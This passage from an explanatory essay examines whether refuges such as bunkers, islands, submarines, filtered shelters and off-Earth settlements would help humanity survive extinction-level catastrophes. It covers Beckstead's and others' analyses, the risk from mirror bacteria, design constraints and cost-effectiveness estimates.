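Whether humanity would need the people in a new refuge depends on who else survives. Beckstead found that many people already live or work in places that would partly serve as refuges. The figures below are from 2014 or earlier.

| Existing refuge | Who could survive there | How long they could hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss shelters | The whole population of 7.6 million, with a million spaces to spare | 4.5 months on stored food |
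| Government bunkers | Officials in at least nine countries | Mostly secret |
| Private shelters | About 10,000 people with access to one company's shelters | Six months to five years, according to the company |
| Nuclear submarines | Crews of more than 100 on each of 59 American submarines | More than 90 days under water |
| Largely uncontacted peoples | More than 100 separate peoples | Indefinitely, if the land around them stays healthy |

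If people in these places would survive nine in ten of the disasters that a new refuge could withstand, the new refuge would matter only in the tenth. Beckstead thought the uncontacted peoples would be especially hard to wipe out, because they meet few outsiders who could infect them and know how to live without electricity or imported food. He doubted that any catastrophe mild enough for a refuge to help would kill all of them at once.

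The bunkers and submarines are less useful as refuges than one would expect from how many there are. Officials might not reach a bunker in the minutes after a missile warning. The US government originally built Mount Weather, one of its main bunkers, for men only, and the navy had long kept women off its submarines, so many of the people most likely to survive would have been in all-male groups that could not repopulate.

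Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argued that Cold War shelters would not improve humanity's chances of survival in a true extinction event. People would enter them only after the alarm, and if a germ had a long incubation period, some would carry it inside. He wanted a refuge that was always occupied and could support its occupants for decades. Existing refuges therefore greatly reduce the value of a new one in a short disaster that comes with a warning, but reduce it much less if the danger is a slow-acting germ or contamination that lasts for years.

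### Where each catastrophe falls

Beckstead's placements, with his reasons, were as follows.

| Category | Catastrophes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, physics accidents, the shutdown of a simulated universe | A powerful enemy could destroy any survivors, or the destruction is complete |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Enough people, resources and skills remain for recovery without a refuge |
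| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | The damage is permanent or lasts a very long time |
| Possible sole-survivor cases | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | A small group might outlast a danger that kills everyone else |
| Global food crisis | Asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war | Many people survive the first blow but may then starve |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemics, very large wars | Many people survive, but industry and trade may not |

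Physics limits the size of earthquakes, which puts them in the underkill group whatever their power law predicts. The physics accidents in the overkill group include the "strangelet" scenario, in which an experiment creates a hypothetical form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Beckstead also listed cosmic rays but did not assign them to a group.

When a disaster causes lasting environmental damage, people might well survive inside a refuge for a time, so a refuge passes the first part of the test. But waiting there is pointless if conditions outside do not improve.

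### Pandemics and cobalt bombs

The sole-survivor case is the one that would clearly justify building refuges, and people who recommended them had it in mind when they worried about fallout and minimum population sizes. Beckstead looked for disasters that fit this case and found very few. He cited a 1979 estimate by a research office of the US Congress that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35% to 77% of Americans and 20% to 40% of Russians in the first 30 days, which would leave most of the world's population alive. For a conventional war to fit, the two sides would somehow have to annihilate each other simultaneously, and even then uncontacted peoples would survive.

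For pandemics, Beckstead quoted the immunologist Peter Doherty, who thought that none was likely to wipe out the species, since humans survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern medicine. A germ designed to kill everyone is more dangerous, but it would still have to reach isolated people. Beckstead suggested that an attacker could spray it from aircraft over remote settlements or design it to be carried there by animals or the environment. He did not rule out either, but both would take a special effort.

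Beckstead found it more plausible that a pandemic would leave a refuge's occupants as the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced society. If Mokyr is right that industry needed an unusual scientific culture, isolated peoples might survive for thousands of years without developing such a culture. Beckstead added that even people who knew that culture might fail to rebuild.

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing of ordinary cobalt, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. The physicist Leo Szilard described the idea in 1950 and argued that such weapons could cause human extinction. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so 88% of the radioactivity would remain after one year, about as long as most shelters' food would last. Jebari estimated that the radiation would stay lethal for about 60 years, by which time the radioactivity would have fallen by a factor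 of about 2,700. A refuge that could feed its occupants for decades might therefore be the only place with survivors.

Jebari considered a cobalt bomb perfectly feasible for any country with nuclear arms. Beckstead was much more sceptical. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and a British experiment with a radioactive tracer in a bomb failed. According to a 1950 analysis, it was doubtful that the cobalt would absorb enough neutrons and unlikely that the fallout could spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Uneven fallout would leave some areas habitable, and people living there would make a refuge unnecessary.

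### Food crises and social collapse

Dust or soot from an asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Beckstead doubted that extinction would follow. The closest precedent is the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, and neither it nor the many similar eruptions of the past tens of millions of years wiped out humans or their ancestors. Far fewer people today can hunt or farm, but humanity has better technology and can organize on a much larger scale.

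A refuge would hold too little food to help by adding to the world's supply. If the world had a year's food in store when production stopped, that would be 8.2 billion person-years. A refuge that feeds 100 people for ten years holds 1,000 person-years, about one eight-millionth as much.

How people divide the food matters more. A year's supply, shared equally, would keep everyone alive for only a year. If a tenth of the population kept all of it, and none of it spoiled, it would last them ten years. Fighting or a sense of fairness might prevent this, and Beckstead thought a secret, isolated and well-stocked refuge might conceivably be the only place where a group could keep enough food. But an armed group that seized a few grain elevators would do just as well, and a survivalist community might too. He left the question open and thought it deserved more analysis.

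Beckstead suspected that preparing to expand food production quickly would do more good than refuges. The review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) surveys ways to do so, including moving crops to more suitable regions, building greenhouses, growing seaweed and raising cattle on grass and crop residues. It gives priority to maintaining international trade and using crops for food instead of animal feed or biofuel. These measures are meant to feed billions of people, which no refuge could do. But they depend on working governments and trade, so the case for a refuge is stronger when a food crisis coincides with social collapse.

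Beckstead expected more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse. With today's population that is more than 820,000 people, and a refuge with 100 occupants would add about 0.01% to their number. Most houses, farms, mines and grain stores would remain. Hanson had suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because 100 people could not run an industrial society. Beckstead replied that this assumes nobody else is left. Hundreds of thousands of survivors would already include plenty of farmers and hunters.

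A refuge might still offer something other survivors lacked, a group with food, tools and skills already working together in one place. This could matter most after a pandemic, when fear of infection might keep other survivors apart but the occupants of a sealed refuge would know that none of them was infected. Beckstead thought refuge advocates should give this benefit more weight than they had.

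### Disasters nobody has foreseen

Jebari objected to starting from a list of future dangers because no such list will be complete. He called the missing dangers "black swan extinction events" and looked to engineering for ways to prepare for unpredicted failures. Engineers who calculate that a bridge can bear 100 tons may allow only 50 tons on it, or even ten. Humanity's large numbers and wide distribution already provide a similar safety margin.

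Engineers also build safety barriers. Each barrier should be able to stop the failure by itself and should work differently from the others, so that whatever breaches one does not automatically breach the next. A medieval fortress had a moat, high walls, soldiers with boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out. Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient and permanently occupied underground refuges as such a barrier for humanity. His argument does not depend on knowing what the threat will be, which makes it attractive but also hard to test.

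Beckstead conceded that he could not prove Jebari wrong, but argued that an unforeseen disaster would probably resemble the known ones, nearly all of which are too destructive for a refuge, too mild, or dangerous mainly through hunger and collapse. He was generalizing from about 16 kinds of disaster, none of them a clear sole-survivor case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet occurred in a series, would put the chance that the next one is such a case at one in 18. The rule assumes a random sample, though, and a list of dangers that a few writers thought of is hardly random. A one-in-18 chance is low enough to justify Beckstead's default assumption, but not to dismiss Jebari when the possible loss is the whole species.

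Drawing on a review of more than 150 documents about what makes places resilient to global catastrophes, Jehn (2026) argued that no place is safe against all of them. Most disasters would not leave enough time to start building a refuge, so people would have to choose a site before they knew the threat. A single refuge is therefore unlikely to protect against every disaster. Several refuges of different kinds would be less likely to fail together, which fits Jebari's rule that barriers should differ.

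Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) were more hopeful than Beckstead. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, published in the same issue of *Futures* as Beckstead's article, they wrote that refuges "show much promise" and could keep some people alive through many kinds of catastrophe if they were isolated, self-sufficient and well designed. Their ideal refuge would be completely independent of the Earth's surface, which would protect its occupants from both the disaster and hostile survivors. The two articles disagree mostly because they address different questions. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra asked what it would take for a refuge to work, while Beckstead asked how often humanity would be lost without one. A refuge could protect its occupants in a disaster that left a billion people alive outside, but humanity would not have needed it to survive.

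The same distinction applies to a later argument from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The institute's *Pandemic Refuges*, which presents a 2022 paper by Baum and Vanessa Adams, points out that several jurisdictions served as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Their success is good evidence that a government can close off a territory and protect its people, but not that humanity needs such places to survive, because COVID-19 never came close to killing everyone.

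### Mirror bacteria

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in depth against human extinction*, sorted extinction risks by how they start, how they grow to a global scale and how they reach everyone. Beckstead's doubts about pandemics concern the last step, because a germ that spreads from person to person has trouble reaching isolated people. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about an organism that might be able to reach them.

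Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, considered it plausible within the next few decades.

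A mirror bacterium might persist outdoors because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it. Cooper and Sweere cite an experiment in which mirror-image DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. A living cell would be less durable, since drying and heat would kill a mirror bacterium as easily as any other. But an established population would be nearly impossible to remove. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, a co-author of the technical report behind the warning says it would remain in the environment "basically forever".

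Animals, travellers and ocean currents could spread a mirror bacterium. Beckstead had conceded that a germ carried by animals or the environment might reach uncontacted peoples, and this one could do so through soil and water without anyone spreading it deliberately. Adamala and colleagues also feared that it could infect many animals and plants, including crops. Uncontacted peoples depend more directly than others on the plants and animals around them, so the group Beckstead considered hardest to kill could be among the most exposed.

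Physical barriers would still work, however. The handedness of a bacterium's molecules does not make it smaller or more resistant to heat, and the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* notes that sterilization, gloves and masks would remain effective. A refuge with filtered air, clean water and its own food might therefore keep the bacterium out. Because mirror bacteria can reach everyone outdoors but can't easily get through a wall, they are a stronger sole-survivor case than either of the two on Beckstead's list. They also count against his answer to Jebari, because they were missing from the list and came to wide attention within ten years.

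It is much less certain whether the bacterium would kill everyone outside. Adamala and colleagues said only that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. A commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world* gave a less than 1% chance that a mirror bacterium would be a meaningfully worse human pathogen than the original, arguing that antibodies can recognize many kinds of unnatural molecules. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* supports part of this objection. Some ordinary bacteria have capsules made of mirror-image amino acids, and a vaccine based on one of them produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria.

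Cooper and Sweere agreed that antibodies should be able to bind to mirror bacteria. They were concerned about the earlier steps, in which the immune system detects an invader, cuts up its proteins and signals the cells that direct the antibody response. Most of those steps depend on molecular handedness. Cooper and Sweere compared the likely effect to two inherited disorders that each disable part of this process and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment.

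A germ that killed 40% of humanity once would leave 4.9 billion people, far too many for a refuge to matter. But survivors would be exposed to this germ repeatedly. If each exposure killed 40% of those who remained, one person in 10,000 would be alive after 18 exposures, and fewer than 100 people after 36. This is another example of the exponential cutoff. If a few people had immune systems that coped well with the germ, they would survive every exposure, and the number of survivors would level off long before it reached 100.

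A refuge that lasts long enough can open once cobalt-60 has decayed, but a mirror bacterium would still be there after 60 years. Beckstead's test would therefore also place it with lasting environmental damage, where waiting does not help. Once everyone outside was dead, the occupants would need some way to live in a contaminated world. Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones and the sulphonamides, to work against mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues mention engineering crops to resist them. They judged such countermeasures hopelessly inadequate for the planet because nobody could apply them everywhere.

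A few hundred people would need to protect only their own bodies and fields, not the whole planet. But they would have to do so continuously, and a group that small could not run a pharmaceutical industry or replace an antibiotic once bacteria became resistant to it. Unless the refuge held a very large stock of medicines, or many more people than Hanson's 100, it might only postpone extinction.

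## Choosing and testing a refuge design

The builders of a refuge must decide how many people to shelter, for how long, how completely to isolate them and what to give them, usually before they know which disaster is coming. If a few hundred people emerged into a world full of mirror bacteria, how long they survived would depend largely on those decisions, made years earlier.

### Hanson's mine

Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with ample supplies and ways to watch the surface and block the entrance. He worried that desperate people would loot the stores. He also suggested considering how to adapt existing government bunkers to disasters other than nuclear war.

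He based his choice of stores on the size of the group. A hundred people can't make spare parts for a tractor, so he expected modern machines to break down quickly and most books to describe techniques that nobody could use. He argued that on a cosmic scale it hardly matters whether humanity takes 1,000 or 100,000 years to regain its present level, so the refuge should first secure a return to hunting and gathering. This seems to underrate the danger of a slow recovery, because another disaster could wipe out the population while it is still small.

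Hanson proposed filling the mine with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would bring the tools they normally use. They would take turns living in a protected region outside to keep their skills fresh. He also wanted to test whether a refuge could return people to a simple, sustainable way of life by having them live in isolation near one for long periods.

Beckstead had objected that plenty of hunters and farmers would survive outside anyway, but allowed for an exception when social collapse coincides with a global food crisis, since people who live off the land may starve if they have no reserves. In that case, stored food would keep the people in the refuge alive, and their skills would become useful once it ran out. Hunters trained in a desert would be of limited use in a northern forest, so they should practise in a region that resembles the land above the mine.

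### Which disaster, how many people and how long

The right design for a refuge depends on the disaster. Distance and quarantine can stop a germ that only people carry, but a microbe that lives in soil and air requires filters. Fallout requires thick walls and a stay long enough for the radiation to decay, and a decade without harvests mainly requires food.

Hanson's figure of 100 people is low for a group that has to survive without newcomers. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, used a standard formula for the inbreeding that builds up in an isolated population:

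$$F = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^{G}$$

where $N$ is the effective population size and $G$ the number of generations. $F$ is 6.25% for the children of first cousins. If $N$ stays at 100 for 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, $F$ reaches 18%. Keeping it to 5% over the same period takes an effective size of about 390, and keeping it to 1% takes about 1,990. Turyshev stressed that neither percentage is a safety threshold.

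If the group began with an effective size of 100 but grew by 1% a year, as the Māori did in the simulations, $F$ would level off at about 2%. The years after the group leaves the refuge therefore matter more to its genetic diversity than a few decades inside. Stored sperm would add ancestors without adding occupants, and Hanson thought that with it, a single fertile woman might be enough to restart the population. But the equipment would have to work until the population was large enough to do without it. According to Beckstead, the private shelter company Vivos planned to store sperm and eggs alongside a year's food.

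The work of running a refuge also sets its minimum size. Turyshev calculated that keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.87 people, after allowing for leave, training and absence. A refuge with 60 working adults could staff about 12 such posts if those adults did nothing else. The posts would have to cover air, water, power, medicine and surface monitoring, and some people would also have to grow food and raise children.

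The length of stay determines whether a refuge can rely on stored food or must grow its own. At Turyshev's figure of 0.62 kilograms of dry food per person per day, 100 people eat about 23 tonnes a year. To outlast a cobalt bomb for the 60 years that Jebari estimated, they would need about 1,360 tonnes, most of which would spoil long before they ate it. Medicines are even harder to store for that long. Of 91 medicines on the International Space Station with shelf-life records, 54 had a labelled life of three years at most, though a drug does not become useless on its expiry date.

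Equipment also needs enough spare capacity to catch up after breakdowns. Suppose a water recycling plant is out of service for ten days in every 35. It has to process 35 days of waste water in the other 25, so it needs 1.4 times the capacity it would need if it never broke down. With less, the backlog grows with each breakdown and will eventually overflow a tank of any size.

### How isolated, and whether always occupied

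COVID-19 provides the best recent evidence on keeping a germ out. Baum and Adams compared jurisdictions up to January 2022 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Western Australia had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 8,011 in New South Wales. China had an estimated 0.36 deaths per 100,000, compared with 299 in the United States. Outside observers doubt China's reported figures, but Baum and Adams thought the true numbers were still low.

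Neither China nor Western Australia is an island. China has the world's longest land border, and after two people carrying the virus crossed it from Myanmar, the authorities tested more than 280,000 residents. Western Australia is remote and imposed strict quarantine rules, but it exported iron ore throughout. Baum and Adams called such places open refuges because they trade with the outside world, unlike closed refuges, which allow no contact at all.

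The more infectious Omicron variant showed the limits of open refuges. Cases rose in Western Australia after it slightly relaxed its border policy, and it ended its isolation in March 2022, by which time most people had been vaccinated. Shanghai's lockdown that spring was strict enough to cause food shortages. In *China and Western Australia hailed as pandemic refuges despite lacking geographic advantage*, an Australian researcher warned that refuges are hard to maintain and to wind down, and that people's health and well-being suffer.

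Baum and Adams acknowledged that this is only limited evidence for refuges underground or in space. China and Western Australia closed themselves off after the pandemic had begun, and they could trace and contain the infections that got through. A refuge of 100 people could not test a whole district or replace a tenth of its workers, so it has to be sealed much more tightly.

A refuge also has to be closed before a catastrophe reaches it. Baum and colleagues recommended continuous occupation because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will start. They also listed pleasantness as a desirable quality, which is important if volunteers are to live there in years when nothing happens. Rotating the occupants, as Hanson suggested, makes living there easier to bear but requires opening the refuge at each change.

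*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), considers a "silent" germ that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill. If such a germ spreads unnoticed for one month and a new crew enters the refuge every six months, there is a one in six chance that a crew change falls within that month. Keeping newcomers in a separate chamber for several months would remove most of the risk, provided the chamber has its own air.

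### Underground, on an island or under the sea

The main types of refuge fail in different ways.

| Type | Best protection against | Likely causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deep underground | Blast, fallout, hostile survivors | Heat, bad air, machines the occupants can't replace |
| Remote island | Germs that people carry, distant wars, some famines | Tsunamis, migrating birds, infected ships, attackers |
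| Converted nuclear submarine | Blast, fallout, short periods of contamination | Lack of food, nowhere to dock, a crew that can't repopulate |
| Filtered shelter | Microbes in the air | Loss of power, trips outside, exhausted stores |
| Settlement off Earth | Disasters confined to Earth | Dependence on supplies from Earth, completion too late |

Baum and colleagues' ideal refuge is underground and fully independent of the surface. Supplying food is the hardest part of this design. Stored food takes up space. Crops freshen the air but need a lot of light, and drawing it from the surface would compromise the refuge's isolation. Baum and colleagues suggested making food chemically, which uses less energy, though the result may be less pleasant to eat.

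The choice of food affects a refuge's temperature. A person's food provides about 120 watts. If crops under lamps turned 2% of the electricity into food, feeding 100 people would take 600 kilowatts, and nearly all of that would end up as heat in the tunnels. Baum and colleagues proposed piping the heat into the surrounding rock, or building near running groundwater or inside ice. Air is a more urgent problem. On Turyshev's figures, if people were sealed in with 100 cubic metres of air each, about the volume of a small flat, the carbon dioxide level would rise tenfold in 16 hours, whereas a serious fall in oxygen would take days.

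Islands avoid these problems because people can live on them normally. Quarantine kept New Caledonia and American Samoa free of deaths from the 1918 influenza. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green recommended an island several thousand kilometres from large settlements, with 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high for protection from tsunamis. They thought only a few of the world's roughly one million islands might qualify.

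Some of the requirements for a refuge conflict. An uninhabited island is easy to isolate but has no houses or fields. An airstrip speeds the arrival of both people and infections. Weapons deter looters, but a significant military base may attract an attack. Distance does not stop birds, which can carry influenza, or a ship full of infected people looking for somewhere to land.

In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green proposed converting military nuclear submarines into refuges. These submarines can withstand nuclear explosions fairly close by and can supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years. The food supply is less certain, and a submarine has no room for a society to grow. They later suggested using a prepared island as the submarine's port, with bunkers on shore for disasters that reach the island. The submarine would protect people during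 the worst months, and the island would give them somewhere to live afterwards.

### Filtered shelters

A filtered shelter keeps out microbes by pumping in cleaned air to keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. Patel and colleagues studied such shelters as a defence against a "saturating" germ that multiplies in the environment, using mirror bacteria as their example. They assumed that one inhaled particle is enough to infect, that a person breathes a cubic metre of air an hour, and that outdoor air holds an average of 10,000 particles per cubic metre during the first year.

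An unprotected person would then inhale 87.6 million particles in the year. To bring that below one, the shelter and any breathing equipment together have to cut exposure by a factor of about 100 million (10^8), which engineers call 8-log protection. Patel and colleagues expected that fewer than half of essential workers would then be infected, but if particles arrive at random, an average of 0.88 inhaled particles per person would infect about 58%. That standard is meant to keep a country running and is too weak for a refuge. For a 99% chance that none of 100 occupants inhales a particle all year, the factor has to be nearly a trillion.

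Their most protective design would keep pathogens out much as a high-security laboratory keeps them in. Workers would seal a warehouse or gymnasium and supply it with air through two high-efficiency filters in a row. If each stops 99.99% of particles, the pair lets through one in 100 million. Occupants would wear respirators in the main hall and take them off only inside pressurized tents, which would get their air through another filter. In theory, the tents reduce exposure by a factor of four trillion.

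The design is weakest outdoors. Patel and colleagues expected essential workers to spend four hours a day outside, and calculated that their suits would need a protection factor of 43.8 million. Their formula actually gives 14.6 million, but no air-filtering respirator comes close to either figure. The best suits that the engineer Ulrik Horn, a co-author of the report, had found were rated above 50,000. At that rating, a worker would inhale a particle about every five hours outside, or every three minutes once the germ reached the full concentration the report assumes. A sealed suit with its own air supply might do better, but Patel and colleagues had no estimate of how well one performs in practice.

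They knew of no structure tested to the 8-log standard, and recommended building prototypes after a research programme of about six months costing tens of millions of dollars. Testing will be hard because, even with 10 million particles per cubic metre outside, a shelter that just met the standard would let in only one particle for every ten cubic metres of air.

Horn has separately designed a much simpler shelter for about four to six people, an inflatable plastic room with several filters in a row, and has started a company to sell it. It would stand inside a garage or barn to protect it from strong gusts, which could push outside air in. Horn assumed 10 million microbes per cubic metre, a level recorded in dust storms, and wanted at most a 1% chance that any would get in during a year. That takes 14-log protection. Nobody could confirm this level of protection directly, because even in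 air that dirty, only about one microbe would get in every 170 years.

The case therefore depends on tests of the filters. According to Horn, experiments at Los Alamos, where plants handling plutonium had to clean their exhaust air, showed 12-log protection on average and 10-log at worst. Horn thought 14-log was within reach. Patel and colleagues took research from the same laboratory as a sign that each extra filter adds less protection than the one before, and wanted new experiments.

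Horn put the materials at about $10,000 per person. The itemized total is $46,400 for six people, or $7,733 each, and roughly $11,000 each for four. This includes the plastic envelope, power and stored food, but not labour or company overheads. The shelter depends heavily on the world outside. Horn hoped that a government would keep the power grid running, with solar panels, batteries and a propane generator as an alternative. He saw the shelters as a way to keep people alive while others worked out how to live outside again, which could not happen if the occupants were the only people left.

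### Settlements off Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be further from a disaster on Earth than any bunker. Turyshev counts it as a refuge only if it can keep its population alive without supplies from Earth before the disaster happens. Such a settlement reduces the risk of human extinction by $pq$, where $p$ is the chance that everyone on Earth dies and $q$ is the chance that the settlement survives if they do.

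In Turyshev's example, $p$ is 1% over a century and $q$ is 90%, so the reduction is 0.90 percentage points. If the settlement needs 30 years to become independent, it offers no protection for the first 30% of the century, and the reduction falls to 0.63 points. He chose these numbers to show the effect of the delay, not to estimate either risk.

Thirty years may be optimistic. He calculated that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident annually. Making it locally would raise average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Small items matter as much as heavy ones. The blood analyser on the International Space Station uses refrigerated cartridges that last six months, but a settlement that missed a delivery might wait 52 months for the next.

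Biology may prove harder than engineering, because there is no evidence yet on whether people can go through pregnancy, grow up and have healthy children in low gravity. Turyshev thought habitats supported from Earth were a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, but that full independence "cannot yet be dated". Distance also protects against only some catastrophes, since a germ, a software fault or a war could reach both planets' populations.

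Baum and colleagues suggested reducing the cost of space refuges by adding them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway. Turchin and Green noted that people with adequate shelters on Earth could survive most of the disasters that a temporary refuge on the Moon or Mars would escape. The exceptions they gave were very large asteroid impacts, many lethal diseases active at once, and extreme, irreversible warming. If a catastrophe on Earth ended deliveries to a settlement that still needed them, the settlement would last only until its supplies ran out.

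### When to open, and how a bad design shows itself

Opening a refuge too early can undo the protection it gave. People who came out 30 years after a cobalt bomb would face about 52 times the radiation they would have faced after 60 years. But a refuge too small to repopulate the Earth alone can also wait too long, since Hanson recognized that it would have to open at the right moment to help preserve enough people outside. A larger group can wait longer, which is another reason to build for more than the minimum number of people.

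To judge when it is safe to leave, the occupants need instruments that last as long as the refuge, and a way to send out a few people and quarantine them when they return. Before Western Australia opened its border, it had vaccines and could see how other places fared with COVID-19. If the occupants were the last people on Earth, they would have only their own instruments and scouts to learn from.

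Some faults in a design can be found on paper. A list of everything that enters the refuge in an ordinary year shows what it would lack after the disaster. A crew list shows whether the group could have children, and the all-male bunkers and submarines of the Cold War would have failed that check. The group's ages matter too. In Turyshev's model of 1,000 settlers, if births fall by a quarter for five years, the population shrinks by only 1.7% at first, but 20 years later a quarter fewer people reach the age of 20, when the group needs them as parents and workers.

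Whether the group would hold together is harder to predict. Patel and colleagues left the psychology of shelter life and the question of who would be in charge to later research. Turyshev pointed out that whoever controls the air and water can coerce everyone else, and recommended independent safety oversight and a way to resolve disputes. His settlement of 1,000 people would use up 20 tonnes of clean water during a five-day argument over how to restart the water plant.

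The Mars-500 experiment confined six men for 520 days in about 550 cubic metres, and their sleep and behaviour varied widely. They were selected adults with no children to raise, they knew when they would be let out, and they came out in Moscow, where food and shelter were available. Hanson's proposed trial would continue after the occupants left the refuge. They would have to find food and shelter for themselves, and the experimenters would have to resist helping them.

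## Working out whether a refuge is cheap insurance

A refuge that passed Hanson's trial would still have to be worth its price. Like insurance, it costs money every year to protect against something that will probably never happen. Whether it is cheap depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. As in Beckstead's test, that reduction is the chance of the right kind of catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the refuge then makes the difference between human survival and extinction.

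### A worked example

If a refuge costs $K$ in total and operates for $n$ years, the price of the risk it removes is

$$\frac{K}{n\,p\,q}$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise end humanity, and $q$ is the chance that the refuge changes that outcome. The product $npq$ is the extinction risk removed, as long as it is small. The whole fraction is the cost per extinction prevented. Nobody would ever pay that bill, but it puts projects of different sizes on one scale.

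Let $p$ be one in 500,000, Hanson's yearly chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people alive. If a refuge for 100 people survived every such war and its occupants always rebuilt ($q = 1$), operating it for 50 years would remove an extinction risk of one in 10,000. At a total cost of $1 billion, that is $10 trillion per extinction prevented.

The $1 billion is an assumption, since Hanson's chapter gives no price. His later blog post *Compare Refuge, Resort* describes a $2 million shelter that keeps 36 people supplied for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. At that rate, 100 people would cost about $70 million over 50 years. They would also have to be paid to live underground, which at $100,000 a year each adds $500 million, before any spending on spare machinery or a deeper mine. A billion is therefore a reasonable round number, and the results can be scaled in proportion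 for any other figure.

The table varies the two chances and keeps the cost and the 50 years fixed.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Chance the refuge is decisive | Risk removed in 50 years | Cost per extinction prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 (Hanson, soft cutoff) | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 500,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 trillion |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million | $1,000 trillion |
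| 1 in 67 million (Clauset's exponent, soft cutoff) | 100% | 1 in 1.3 million | $1,300 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 (Hanson, hard cutoff) | 1% | 1 in 2,000 | $2 trillion |

The choice of curve and cutoff affects a refuge's cost-effectiveness more than the refuge's quality does. A perfect refuge is less cost-effective with Clauset's exponent than a refuge that works 1% of the time is at Hanson's rate. A refuge that works 1% of the time is also more cost-effective under the hard cutoff than a perfect one is under the soft cutoff, because the hard cutoff makes extinction much more likely.

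### Who gets the benefit

In the most favourable version of the example, the refuge has a one in 10,000 chance of saving 100 living people, so it saves 0.01 lives in expectation, at $100 billion per life. Beckstead called the expected cost per life saved "unimpressive", but added that the cost per future generation allowed to exist could conceivably be impressive.

Preventing the catastrophe itself would do far more for people alive today than a refuge would, even if both reduced extinction risk by the same amount. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post that counts only people already alive, estimates that they would lose 247 billion years of life if everyone died tomorrow. A $1 billion programme with a one in 10,000 chance of preventing such a disaster would save about 25 million expected years of life, at $40 each. The refuge would save about a third of one expected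 year, at $3 billion per year of life. Unlike ordinary insurance, which pays the people who bought it or their families, a refuge would almost entirely benefit people who have not been born.

Matheny counted future lives this way, so he saw the thousands of years that 100 people would need to repopulate the planet as a small setback compared with extinction. His numerical estimate was for a hypothetical asteroid defence, and Newberry later built directly on it in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*.

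Asteroid defence is a useful comparison. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* suggests assuming that it would cost $250 million a year and, following Matheny, that it would be 50% effective against asteroids that threaten extinction. Suppose such an asteroid arrives once in 100 million years. Over 50 years, the defence would cost $12.5 billion and remove a risk of one in 4 million, which works out at $50,000 trillion per extinction prevented. Even the refuge that is decisive 1% of the time looks 50 times cheaper. But the asteroid programme also looks for objects only 140 metres across, which could devastate a region without threatening the species, so people alive today have their own reason to pay for it.

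### What governments would pay for

American agencies judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost using the value of a statistical life. This is an estimate of what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied this standard to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimated that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and expected it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

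Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley valued these lives at only $7 million each, discounted the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, and still got $646 billion. They thought a reduction of 0.5 percentage points was a better estimate.

The refuge falls far short on the same test. It would save 0.01 expected lives, worth $118,000 at $11.8 million per life. A fairer calculation would also count milder disasters, which the occupants might survive while many others died. Shulman and Thornley combined published estimates into a 17% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, or about 9% in 50 years. Even if all 100 occupants always survived such a catastrophe while five in nine people outside died, the refuge would save about five expected lives, worth $58 million, or 6%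 of its cost.

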